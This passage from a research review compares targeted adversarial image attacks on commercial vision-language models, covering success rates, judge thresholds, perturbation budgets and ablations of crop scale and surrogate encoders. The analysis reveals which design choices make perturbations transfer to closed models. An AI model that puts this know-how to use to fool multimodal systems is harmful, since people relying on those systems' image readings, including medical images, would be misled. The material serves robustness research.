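| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 94.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 11.2 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.3 | 76.3 | 75.5 | 86.7 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.5 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.3 | 19.4 | 17.9 | 28.4 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

The original and rerun results differ by at most two points on these three models at every threshold. One FOA-Attack author works at the same university as the M-Attack group, but the others do not. Lu and colleagues measured a 91.2% success rate for M-Attack on GPT-4o, which is consistent with these results. M-Attack's success on the models of early 2025 is therefore well established.

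FOA-Attack had a higher success rate than M-Attack on every model in this test. Its success rate on GPT-4.1 was 95.6% at a threshold of 0.3 and 77.3% at 0.5. On Claude-3.7, the rates were 36.4% and 15.8% at the same thresholds. Part of its lead may come from its second attempt with five cluster centres, which M-Attack did not get.

Setting the threshold at 0.3 makes a large difference because the judge gives only a few distinct scores. In the original M-Attack test, every model has the same success rate at 0.4 as at 0.5, and the same rate at 0.6 as at 0.7. The scores are probably the round numbers that mark the ranges in the judge's instructions, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If so, many successes at the default threshold scored exactly 0.3. Raising the threshold to 0.4 removes 29% of M-Attack's successes on GPT-4o and 72% on Claude-3.5, so most of its successes on Claude-3.5 were the weakest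 that the test counts.

M-Attack's crop matching had no clear advantage over the older AnyAttack on Claude-3.5. At a threshold of 0.3, AnyAttack's success rate was 21.1% and M-Attack's was 19.4%, a difference within the margin of error for 1,000 pairs. Above 0.3, M-Attack was ahead, with 5.5% against 4.6%.

### The disputed baseline

The two groups report similar success rates for M-Attack but not for AttackVLM, and the gap widens when both use a threshold of 0.3. At that threshold, with the largest CLIP surrogate, Jia and colleagues measured AttackVLM's success rate at 69.9% on GPT-4o and 55.8% on Gemini-2.0, while Li and colleagues measured 2% and 1%. M-Attack's lead over whole-image matching on GPT-4o is therefore about 17 points in Jia and colleagues' results and about 90 points in Li and colleagues' results.

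Jia and colleagues probably copied the keyword scores for M-Attack and AttackVLM in the FOA-Attack paper from the earlier paper by Li and colleagues. The M-Attack scores match the original ones in all nine cases, and the AttackVLM scores match in nearly all. If so, AttackVLM's low keyword scores were measured on the images that Li and colleagues made, not on the images behind the 69.9%, and don't count against that higher figure.

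The M-Attack-V2 paper supports the lower estimates for AttackVLM. Zhao and colleagues found success rates of 1 to 4% on 1,000 pairs and five newer models. M-Attack succeeds easily against two of these models, so general robustness can't explain the low rates. However, the paper shares authors with the original M-Attack paper and may use the same implementation of AttackVLM. A third group would have to run both versions of AttackVLM on the same model to resolve the disagreement.

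### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on several models from 2025, using 100 pairs and GPT-4o as the judge. Its success rate was 99% on GPT-4o, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67% on Claude 3.7 with extended thinking. On GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, it succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 98% for M-Attack and 94% for FOA-Attack.

ASRs this high can't be used to rank the attacks on GPT-5. The share of descriptions with all the keywords leaves more room for differences, but the gaps are small for 100 pairs, with M-Attack-V2 at 30%, M-Attack at 25% and FOA-Attack at 23%. Of the four models, only Claude 3.7 left M-Attack-V2 much room for improvement. M-Attack-V2 reached 67% on it, well above the 37% that Li and colleagues measured for M-Attack, although they tested the model without extended thinking.

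The results on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 have another weakness. Zhao and colleagues chose their surrogate ensemble by testing several candidates on these same three models and keeping the one with the most balanced results, so it might do less well on other models.

### The retest of October 2026

The October 2026 revision of the M-Attack-V2 paper covers six newer models. Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs and replaced GPT-4o as the judge with GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the victims. The success rates are percentages:

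| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, best of three surrogates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| SGHA-Attack | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SSA-CWA | 11 | 12 | 13 | 17 | 26 | 10 |
| AnyAttack | 28 | 19 | 22 | 31 | 49 | 34 |
| M-Attack | 40 | 40 | 24 | 85 | 95 | 88 |
| FOA-Attack | 44 | 45 | 22 | 87 | 97 | 92 |
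| M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 61 | 76 | 97 | 98 | 95 |
| MPCAttack | 48 | 38 | 49 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

M-Attack-V2 uses the same surrogate ensemble as in the earlier experiments, so its lead on the three GPT-6 models can't come from choosing surrogates to suit them. On the other three models, M-Attack and FOA-Attack already succeed at least 85% of the time. M-Attack-V2 still clearly beats them on Claude Sonnet 5.5, but its lead on Grok 4.7 is too small to mean much.

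MPCAttack, which Yuanbo Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, also uses two surrogates from outside the CLIP family, so its row is not directly comparable with the others. M-Attack-V2 reaches 73% on GPT-6 Astra when two such models are added to its ensemble.

The keyword scores are again less impressive than the headline figures. M-Attack-V2 got all the target's keywords into the description in 48% of cases on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 47% on Grok 4.7, but only 16 to 20% on the GPT-6 models. The loosest score, which requires at least a quarter of the keywords, should be corrected for chance. AttackVLM hardly ever succeeded, yet 11 to 18% of its images met this threshold, probably because long descriptions contain common words such as "person" or "table". Some of the matches in M-Attack's 51% on GPT-6 Astra are probably accidental too.

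SGHA-Attack's success rates of 1 to 4% may not reflect the full method's performance. Haobo Wang and colleagues introduced this targeted attack in 2026. It aligns images at several levels and uses pictures generated by Stable Diffusion as additional anchors. Wang and colleagues did not release those pictures, so Zhao and colleagues used the fallback in the official code, which takes the target image itself as the anchor. They also averaged the objective over three CLIP encoders, whereas the official code attacks only one. With a single encoder, the success rate was at most 2% on all six models. These results show that the released code works poorly on these models, but the full method has not been tested on them.

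### How the vendors changed places

M-Attack allows the best comparison over time, because its surrogates, budget and number of steps stayed the same. Its success rates on 100 pairs, in per cent, are:

| Vendor | Models of 2024 and 2025 | Models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 95, GPT-4.5 95, GPT-5 98 | GPT-6 Astra 40, GPT-6.1 Sol 40, GPT-6 Luna 24 |
| Google | Gemini-2.0 78 | Gemini 3.8 Flash 88 |
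| Anthropic | Claude-3.5 29, Claude-3.7 37 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 85 |

OpenAI's models went from the most vulnerable to the least, while Anthropic's went from the least vulnerable to nearly as vulnerable as Google's. The change of judge is an obvious possible cause. With GPT-4o as the judge, M-Attack's ASR on OpenAI's models was higher than its loosest keyword score, for example 98% compared with 89% on GPT-5. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, it is lower, at 40% compared with 51% on GPT-6 Astra. The new judge may therefore score similarity more strictly or count keyword matches more leniently.

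Neither possibility explains the reversal. A stricter judge would lower the rates for all vendors, but Claude's rate nearly tripled. A judge that accepted keyword matches more readily would raise every keyword score, but the share of descriptions with at least half the keywords fell from 65% on GPT-5 to 34% on GPT-6 Astra, while rising from 18% on Claude-3.5 to 71% on Sonnet 5.5.

Results from a different group, Yuan and colleagues, also show that Claude is more vulnerable than GPT. On 1,000 pairs, their FRA-Attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on Claude-Opus-4.6 and 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4. The reversal therefore does not depend on one judge, one attack or the usual 100 pairs, and it began before GPT-6.

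Tests that use only a model's replies can't show why M-Attack's success rate fell. The companies may have changed the vision encoder, its training data or the way they resize pictures. OpenAI may also have trained its newer models on altered images, or added a step that cleans pictures before the model receives them.

Tests on open models suggest that the encoder matters more than whether a model is closed. In Jia and colleagues' test on 1,000 pairs at a threshold of 0.5, FOA-Attack succeeded on 79.6% of pairs with LLaVA-1.5-7B, 75.1% with GPT-4o, 70.7% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 35.3% with Gemma-3-12B. A high rate is expected for LLaVA because it uses a CLIP encoder, but GPT-4o, which is closed, was almost as vulnerable, while Gemma, which is open, was much harder to fool. If GPT-4o's encoder responded to these alterations much as CLIP does and Claude-3.5's did not, which is only a guess, a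 later change of encoder at either company could have reversed the order without any deliberate defence by OpenAI or carelessness by Anthropic.

### How stable the 2026 figures are

FOA-Attack succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, compared with 40% for M-Attack. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so this difference is not evidence that FOA-Attack is better. M-Attack-V2's 20-point lead over M-Attack is large enough to be evidence of a real improvement.

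Repeated measurements in the same paper vary more than one would like. Zhao and colleagues report M-Attack-V2's success rate several times with nominally the same settings, once in the main comparison and again in tests of the perturbation budget and the step size. They also repeated the comparison on 1,000 pairs, without Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table gives all these rates in per cent:

| Victim model | M-Attack-V2, main test | M-Attack-V2, budget test | M-Attack-V2, step-size test | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs | FOA-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs |
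|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 | 68 | 69 | 53 | 36 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 64 | 69 | 52 | 33 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76 | 58 | 72 | 61 | 24 | 32 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 94 | 100 | 88 | 78 | 72 |

The commercial models ran with their default random sampling, so the same picture can get different descriptions. This could explain the difference between 60% and 68% on GPT-6 Astra, but probably not the difference between 76% and 58% on GPT-6 Luna. Even with two separate samples of 100 pairs, a difference of at least 18 points would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and reusing the same pairs should reduce the variation further. Luna's keyword scores also differ, with 78% and 53% on the loosest score, which rules out a misprint in a single cell. The paper does not explain the gap, but the runs may have used different altered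 images or model versions.

At a budget of 16, the budget test also repeats the main test's figures for the older attacks and gives new figures only for M-Attack-V2. As a result, M-Attack-V2's lead over M-Attack on GPT-6 Astra is 20 points in one table and 28 in the other.

The 1,000-pair test is the best basis for comparing the attacks because its margin of error is at most about three points. M-Attack-V2 leads M-Attack by 25 to 29 points on the GPT-6 models, 16 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 10 on Grok 4.7. FOA-Attack is now clearly ahead of M-Attack on four of the five models, but eight points behind on GPT-6 Luna. Zhao and colleagues tested FOA-Attack with the altered images from its official release, so its rates can't be due to a poor reimplementation.

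Most success rates are lower on 1,000 pairs than on 100. M-Attack drops from 40% to 28% on GPT-6 Astra and from 88% to 72% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 2025, it dropped from 95% to 87% on GPT-4o. All the attacks use the same 100 pairs, so an unusually easy sample would raise all their rates. This seems to have happened, so figures from the 100-pair sample, including the well-known 95%, are probably somewhat too high.

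One weakness of the larger test is that people labelled only 100 of the 1,000 target images with keywords, and GPT-6 Astra labelled the other 900. To check these labels, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label the 100 that people had labelled. Its keywords led to the same verdict as the human ones in 87 to 93% of cases, depending on how many keywords had to match. Overall keyword scores differed by up to nine points. The ASR does not use the keywords, so the labelling does not affect the rates above.

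### Smaller budgets

A budget of 16 is generous, and a smaller one makes the alteration harder to see. The following ASR figures, in per cent, come from 100 pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and Claude-3.5 are from the original M-Attack paper, and the rest are from the revised M-Attack-V2 paper:

| Attack | Victim model | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | 26 | 82 | 95 |
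| M-Attack | Gemini-2.0 | 11 | 46 | 78 |
| M-Attack | Claude-3.5 | 1 | 5 | 29 |
| M-Attack | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 23 | 40 |
| M-Attack | GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 | 18 | 40 |
| M-Attack | GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| M-Attack | Grok 4.7 | 24 | 75 | 95 |
| M-Attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 47 | 88 |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 44 | 68 |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 51 | 64 |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 49 | 58 |
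| M-Attack-V2 | Grok 4.7 | 57 | 98 | 100 |
| M-Attack-V2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 69 | 94 |

On four of the five newer models, M-Attack-V2 with a budget of 8 did at least as well as M-Attack with a budget of 16. The exception is Gemini 3.8 Flash, where M-Attack-V2 succeeded 69% of the time and M-Attack 88%. M-Attack-V2 therefore needs roughly half the permitted change to do as well as M-Attack, but it is still unreliable when the permitted change is very small. At a budget of 4, it fails on the GPT-6 models at least four times out of five, and Grok 4.7 is the only model on which it succeeds more than half the time.

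M-Attack's success rates on Gemini-2.0 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are very similar at the two smaller budgets, at 11% and 9% with a budget of 4, and 46% and 47% with a budget of 8. The sensitivity of Google's encoder to this attack seems not to have changed between these models. The rates on GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra are far apart at every budget, including a budget of 4, where they are 26% and 4%.

### Chest X-rays and overhead photographs

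The usual source images are everyday photographs, which resemble the pictures that CLIP learned from. To test less familiar material, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with chest X-rays from the ChestMNIST collection and overhead photographs from PatternNet. The target images, the budget and the other settings stayed the same. The ASR in per cent was:

| Source images | Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
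|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead photographs | AnyAttack | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Overhead photographs | M-Attack | 93 | 48 | 91 |
| Overhead photographs | M-Attack-V2 | 93 | 73 | 97 |
| Chest X-rays | AnyAttack | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Chest X-rays | M-Attack | 92 | 31 | 96 |
| Chest X-rays | M-Attack-V2 | 97 | 83 | 95 |

Crop matching works about as well on these images as on everyday photographs. On Claude 3.7, M-Attack-V2 did better on X-rays (83%) than in the earlier test on photographs (67%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that visually simple pictures contain fewer familiar cues, which makes consistent target content more important. A plain grey X-ray may also have less content of its own to interfere with the alteration. These explanations are similar, and comparing busy and plain photographs would test both without changing the subject matter.

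The medical test still used the usual target images, so a success means that the model described an X-ray as something like a dog or a street, which a radiologist would notice at once. A dangerous alteration would make a healthy chest look diseased to the model, or the reverse. The target would then have to be another X-ray, and general-purpose encoders such as CLIP probably give all chest X-rays similar embeddings. Matching one X-ray to another might therefore change little that matters for the diagnosis.

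## Ablations of cropping: which image, what scale, how many crops

In an ablation, researchers change or remove one part of a method and leave the rest alone. This can show how much cropping contributes to an attack, as long as the effect is larger than the variation between runs. Comparing complete attacks can't show this, because they also differ in their surrogates, losses and step sizes.

### Which image to crop

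Li and colleagues ran M-Attack with different pairings of crops and whole images. The ASR figures, in per cent, are:

| Pairing | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0 | Claude-3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-global (no crops) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Local-global (source crops only) | 93 | 83 | 22 | 66 |
| Local-local (both cropped) | 95 | 78 | 26 | 66 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from cropping the source image, which raised the average from 4% to 66%. Cropping the target image as well left the average unchanged, with small changes in both directions on individual models. Global-local matching, which crops only the target, lost most of the improvement.

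Local-global matching does as well as local-local matching, even though it uses no crops of the target. The benefit of cropping the source therefore does not come from extra information about the target, which counts against one reading of the claim that cropping transfers "semantic details".

Without crops, the surrogate ensemble reaches 5% on GPT-4o. This is hardly better than the 2% that Li and colleagues measured for AttackVLM, which uses a single encoder, so the ensemble doesn't explain M-Attack's success.

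However, the size of the cropping effect depends on the disputed baseline. If Jia and colleagues' much higher rate for whole-image matching with one encoder is right, whole-image matching with several encoders should do far better than 5%, and source crops add much less than this comparison suggests. *Mosaic* (2026), which uses random crops in an attack with a different aim, reports that both very small crops and no cropping did worse on GPT-4o. That supports the finding that cropping helps but doesn't establish by how much.

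### Rotation, translation and colour

Li and colleagues also tried other random changes in place of crops. Rotation and translation (shifting the picture sideways or up and down) worked fairly well, but colour jitter, which randomly changes properties such as brightness and saturation, did not.

Cropping is not essential, since shifting or rotating the picture brings much of the same benefit without magnifying a piece of it. Crops, shifts and rotations all change which pixels fall into which patch, while colour jitter leaves every pixel in place. The results suggest that an alteration transfers better if it works at many alignments between the picture and the patch grid.

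Variety apparently has to be geometric to prevent overfitting. Changes of brightness and colour helped IAU-FOA a lot, but it used them in addition to cropping. In place of cropping, they seem to do little, although a gentler jitter than IAU-FOA's would also vary the encoder's input much less.

Li and colleagues' explanation is still defensible, because rotation and translation also change the local view. Shifting an image by a tenth of its width and a tenth of its height removes 19% of its area, so the shift is a mild crop without enlargement. A wrap-around shift would be a cleaner test, because content that leaves on the right would reappear on the left, changing the patches without losing any content. If wrap-around shifts worked as well as crops, the local content of the crops could not be the main reason for transfer.

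Random geometric changes were already used in this field before M-Attack. Lu and colleagues list random resizing with padding, translation and block-wise changes among the established ways to improve transfer. M-Attack's contribution is perhaps more the finding that a simple change of this kind works so well against commercial models than a new principle.

Lu and colleagues found a similar benefit from varying the source pictures instead of the views. With 2 source pictures, their universal attack on GPT-4o succeeded 95.0% of the time on those pictures but 9.0% of the time on new ones. With 20 source pictures, the success rate fell to 85.5% on the source pictures and rose to 61.7% on new ones. Because this is transfer between pictures rather than between models, it supports the overfitting explanation only by analogy.

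### How large the crops should be

Li and colleagues also compared four crop scales. The table shows the average ASR across GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and Claude-3.5. The two middle columns contain values calculated for square crops, assuming every area in the range is equally likely. The last row repeats the run without crops.

| Crop scale | Average crop area | Pairs of crops with no overlap | Average ASR |
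|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 25% | about 5% | 40% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 50% | under 1% | 61% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 70% | none | 67% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 75% | none | 66% |
| 1.0 only | 100% | none | 4% |

The exact range matters little as long as it includes large crops. The one-point difference between the two best ranges is too small to matter, and the six-point gap to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 is about equal to the margin of error for 300 attempts.

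Using only small crops was clearly worse, but how much worse depended on the model. Across the four crop-scale ranges, the ASR ran from 57% to 95% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 26% on Claude-3.5. The lowest rates almost certainly came from the smallest crops. If so, their average of 40% across the three models implies about 63% on Gemini-2.0, not far below the 78% reached there with crops from 0.5 to 1.0. Testing only one model would have been misleading, because small crops seem to weaken the attack only modestly on Gemini-2.0 but make it fail on Claude-3.5.

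The result is consistent with the condition that crops should overlap, but the condition as stated doesn't explain it, because about 95% of pairs overlap even with the smallest crops. The amount of overlap varies much more with crop size. Two square crops that each cover a quarter of the picture share on average 44% of their area, while two that each cover three quarters share 90%. Li and colleagues' explanation therefore needs the stronger condition that crops should overlap a lot.

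Zhao and colleagues' gradient measurements support the same conclusion. They found that the gradients from two crops were largely unrelated when the crops' intersection over union was below 0.8. Only about 2% of pairs of quarter-area crops reach 0.8, compared with about a third of pairs in M-Attack's usual range.

Small crops may also do badly because the victim model receives the whole picture, while every crop from the range 0.1 to 0.4 shows less than half of it. When the range is 0.1 to 0.9, half of the crops cover at least half of the picture, and the attack regains most of the lost success.

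The other possible reason is that small target crops often miss the main subject, so many steps move the source image towards the wrong content. The scale test evidently cropped both images, because its figures for the range from 0.5 to 1.0 are the same as those for local-local matching. Repeating the test with a whole target image would remove this problem.

Average ASR falls from 66% with crops of 50% to 100% of the picture to 4% with the whole picture, but Li and colleagues did not test the range in between, which would be the most informative. Crops that cover 90% to 100% of a 224-pixel picture show nearly all of it but can start up to 11 pixels from its edge, which is most of a 16-pixel patch. If such crops gave most of the benefit, the cause would have to be the changing alignment with the patch grid, whereas if they gave little, closer views would matter. Using crops of a single size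 would also help, because it would vary the position without varying the magnification.

### How many crops per step

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of source crops in M-Attack-V2, normally ten, on five of their newer victim models. The ASR on GPT-6 Astra was 62% with 5 crops and 70% with 40, and on GPT-6.1 Sol it was 60% with 5 and 70% with 40. On GPT-6 Luna it ranged from 58% to 80% across the tested crop counts and auxiliary image weights, with no consistent trend. On Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash it stayed between 91% and 100% at every setting, which leaves little room for a difference.

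Neither increase alone exceeds the noise. On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2's rate at nominally identical settings varied from 60% to 69%, a range as large as the gain from 35 additional crops. The agreement between Astra and Sol is only mild evidence of a real effect, because both tests used the same pictures and the two models come from the same company and may share an encoder.

One would expect a small gain, because averaging even 5 independent crops removes most of the variance. Using 40 crops also takes eight times as much computation per step as using 5, by Zhao and colleagues' count, so an attacker with limited computing time might do better to use it on something else.

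### How many references for the target

M-Attack-V2 replaces varied target crops with auxiliary images, whose settings seem to matter even less. Zhao and colleagues tried one to five auxiliary images and several momentum values, and the ASR on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed between 58% and 71% in all runs. Raising the combined weight of the auxiliary images from 0.3 to 1.0 changed the ASR by at most 10 points.

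For an alteration that has to work on any picture, the number of target views has a much larger effect. Lu and colleagues report these success rates on pictures that their attack had not used before, in per cent:

| Target views | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 15.9 |
| 8 | 64.7 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| 16 | 61.7 | 60.7 | 17.3 |

Increasing the number of views from two to four gives a large gain on all three models. Beyond four, the rates rise and fall by a few points without a clear pattern. Lu and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the diminishing benefit of averaging.

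The extra steps that come with more views in this attack do not explain the improvement from two views to four. With two views, 20 source pictures and 300 passes, the algorithm takes 12,000 steps and reaches 42.0% on GPT-4o. With four views and 50 passes, it takes 4,000 steps and reaches 54.7%. The four-view version may still have had a better starting point, because the attack learns that point with the same kind of views.

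These results are consistent with M-Attack, where cropping the target hardly mattered. On the source pictures, adding several random target views to the universal baseline changed the ASR only from 66.7% to 68.5% on GPT-4o and from 61.3% to 61.0% on Gemini-2.0. It helped more on new pictures, where the rates rose by about eight points. An alteration made for one picture can use whatever that picture contains. When the picture varies, only the target stays the same, so a clear representation of it probably matters more.

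The choice of views matters as well as their number. Adding the view centred on the surrogate's point of highest attention raised the ASR on the source pictures to 78.0% on GPT-4o and 68.5% on Gemini-2.0. This suggests that random target crops weaken the attack when they miss the main subject. M-Attack's target crops probably miss it less often because they cover at least half of the picture.

### Removing parts of M-Attack-V2

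Zhao and colleagues also removed components of M-Attack-V2 while keeping its surrogate ensemble. The figures are ASR in per cent on 100 pairs, with the change in brackets:

| Version | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 58 | 68 |
| One crop per step | 44 (−14) | 57 (−11) |
| One crop per step, no auxiliary images | 32 (−26) | 49 (−19) |
| No momentum | 46 (−12) | 70 (+2) |

Removing the extra crops and the auxiliary images together causes drops of 26 points on Luna and 19 on Astra. These drops are larger than the spread between repeated runs (18 points on Luna and 9 on Astra) and larger than the sampling error normally expected with 100 pairs.

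The evidence for the extra crops alone is weaker. The 14-point drop on Luna is smaller than the spread between repeated runs on that model, and the 11-point drop on Astra is only slightly larger. But all six keyword scores also fell. On Astra, the share of descriptions with at least half of the keywords fell from 56% to 39%. Averaging over several crops therefore probably helps, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

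The effect of the auxiliary images is harder to judge. When the attack uses only one crop per step, removing the images lowers the score by another 12 points on Luna and 8 on Astra, though either drop could be noise. With ten crops, removing the images lowers the loosest keyword score on Astra only slightly, from 79% to 75%. Zhao and colleagues emphasise a larger drop on Luna, in the share of descriptions with at least half of the keywords.

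The table shows no reliable effect of momentum. The 12-point difference on Luna is within that model's usual variation, and on Astra the attack did slightly better without momentum. Luna is a poor model for such comparisons in general. When Zhao and colleagues raised M-Attack's step size from 0.25 to 0.5, 1 and 1.275, its ASR on Luna went from 31% to 41%, 21% and 39%, a sequence that no plausible effect of step size would produce.

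The earlier comparison of plain sign steps with the Adam version also includes a run with momentum but no rescaling. The Adam version did best on all three models, and momentum alone beat plain sign steps only on Claude 3.7, where it reached 57%, about halfway between the other two. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, momentum alone reached 87%, against 90% for plain sign steps and 97% for the Adam version, and on GPT-4o it was slightly below both.

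The results for momentum are a problem for the explanation that M-Attack-V2 works by removing noise from the gradients. If single-crop gradients have a cosine of 0.025 with each other, as the measured similarities suggest, one can calculate how closely each version follows the average gradient over all crops. A momentum of 0.9 removes about as much noise as averaging 19 successive gradients, provided that the picture changes little in the meantime:

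| Crops per step | Momentum | Cosine with the average gradient (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.16 |
| 1 | yes | 0.57 |
| 10 | no | 0.45 |
| 10 | yes | 0.91 |
| 40 | yes | 0.98 |

By this calculation, removing momentum should hurt slightly more than going from ten crops to one. On Astra, using one crop lowered the score by 11 points, while removing momentum didn't lower it at all. The calculation leaves out the Adam rescaling and the fact that the alteration is a sum of many steps, which averages out some noise even without momentum. Still, if less noise were the whole reason for the gain, the two removals should have had more similar effects.

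The momentum values in the sensitivity test are also puzzling because they go up to 1.2. Above 1, older gradients count for more than newer ones. At 1.2, in the published Adam version, the first five steps would still carry about 60% of the weight at the end of the attack, yet the ASR on Astra and Sol never fell below 58%. Either the sweep used a different formula, or the success rate depends surprisingly little on most of the attack's gradients.

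Zhao and colleagues used a single random seed for all their experiments, so their ablations don't measure how much the success rate depends on which crops the attack drew. The one-crop version also did about a tenth of the computation of the full attack, since both ran for the same number of steps. Running it for ten times as many steps would show whether averaging crops within a step is better than using the same crops one after another.

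Even so, the ablation helps explain M-Attack-V2's lead over M-Attack. At the same budget, M-Attack reached 24% on Luna and 40% on Astra, only 8 and 9 points below M-Attack-V2 with one crop and no auxiliary images. Most of the lead therefore comes from the extra crops and auxiliary images together. The rest could come from the new surrogate ensemble and momentum, or from chance.

Yuan and colleagues, a separate group, confirmed that the complete M-Attack-V2 improves on M-Attack. In their test on 1,000 pairs and three commercial models, M-Attack succeeded on 23.0%, 45.6% and 26.8% of the pairs, and M-Attack-V2 on 38.8%, 66.7% and 45.4%. With that many pairs, gains of 16 to 21 points are far too large to be sampling error. The evidence for the individual components still comes from runs on 100 pairs.

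## Ablations of the surrogate ensemble

Cropping varies the view of the picture, and a surrogate ensemble also varies the model that processes it. Li and colleagues use several encoders for two reasons. They assume that vision models share some features, and that an alteration that works on several encoders at once relies on these shared features and so transfers to unknown models. They also expect small patches to add detail and large ones to preserve the layout. In their example images, alterations computed on encoders with patch sizes 14 and 16 do show finer patterns than those computed with patch size 32.

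They attribute this to the encoders' fields of perception, but self-attention gives every patch token access to the whole picture at any patch size. A better explanation is the first layer, which turns each patch into 768 numbers in ViT-B encoders. A 16 by 16 pixel patch contains 768 colour values, while a 32 by 32 patch contains 3,072, so ViT-B/32 has to discard at least three quarters of the independent ways a patch can change.

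### Removing encoders from M-Attack

Li and colleagues report that M-Attack loses about 40% of its ASR and KMR without the ensemble. An average ASR of 66% would drop to 40% if they mean a proportion and to 26% if they mean percentage points. They also say that cropping and the ensemble help more together than separately, and their figures support this. AttackVLM, which has neither, averages about 1%, while the ensemble alone reaches 4%, crops alone 26 to 40%, and both together 66%. This comparison again depends on the disputed low rates for whole-image matching.

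M-Attack's three encoders are OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, and a much larger CLIP model, ViT-g/14, trained on LAION. Removing them one at a time gives these ASR figures, in per cent:

| Ensemble | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0 | Claude-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95 | 78 | 26 |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91 | 81 | 3 |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85 | 76 | 17 |
| Without LAION ViT-g/14 | 66 | 39 | 17 |

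The attack on Claude-3.5 depends on ViT-B/32. Removing that encoder makes no clear difference to the attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0, which depend on the LAION model. The keyword scores follow the same pattern. Without ViT-B/32, the share of Claude-3.5's descriptions with at least a quarter of the keywords falls from 24% to 6%.

The results suggest that each encoder helps the attack succeed against some victim models, and that the ensemble combines these gains. If the ensemble worked mainly by isolating features that all vision models share, one would expect the same encoder to matter most for every victim.

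Li and colleagues conclude that Claude responds more to consistent content and the other two models to detail. As support, they state in their appendix that local-global matching works better than local-local matching on Claude-3.5, but their ablation found a small gap in the opposite direction.

They also tried replacing one of the CLIP encoders with BLIP-2. Success rose on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0 and fell on Claude-3.5. The CLIP-only ensemble in this comparison has the same scores as the run without ViT-B/16, so it evidently consists of ViT-B/32 and the LAION model. If BLIP-2, whose vision encoder has a patch size of 14, replaced ViT-B/32, the loss on Claude-3.5 can't be attributed to BLIP-2's different architecture, because removing ViT-B/32 is harmful anyway.

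### Transfer from one encoder to another

Zhao and colleagues chose the ensemble for M-Attack-V2 from a larger pool, which also included DINOv2, a family of encoders that learned from pictures without captions. They first computed alterations on each encoder alone, without the multiple crops and auxiliary images, and measured over 1,000 images how well these worked in the others. The scores appear to be cosine similarities to the target. Part of the matrix reads:

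| Computed on | OpenAI B/16 | LAION B/16 | OpenAI B/32 | LAION B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, patch 14 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| LAION CLIP, patch 14 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| OpenAI B/16 | – | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| LAION B/16 | 0.57 | – | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| OpenAI B/32 | 0.55 | 0.53 | – | 0.49 |
| LAION B/32 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 | – |
| DINOv2 Base, patch 14 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

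Scores in the matrix can be reliably compared only within a column. Encoders give different similarity scores to the same pair of unrelated images, and the matrix has no row for unaltered images that would show each encoder's baseline.

Transfer between patch sizes is the hardest kind, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, but only when the target is a patch-32 encoder. Alterations computed on one patch-32 encoder score 0.49 or 0.58 on the other, while those computed on any other encoder score at most 0.39 on either. Alterations computed on patch-32 encoders do about as well on each patch-16 encoder as those computed on the other patch-16 encoder.

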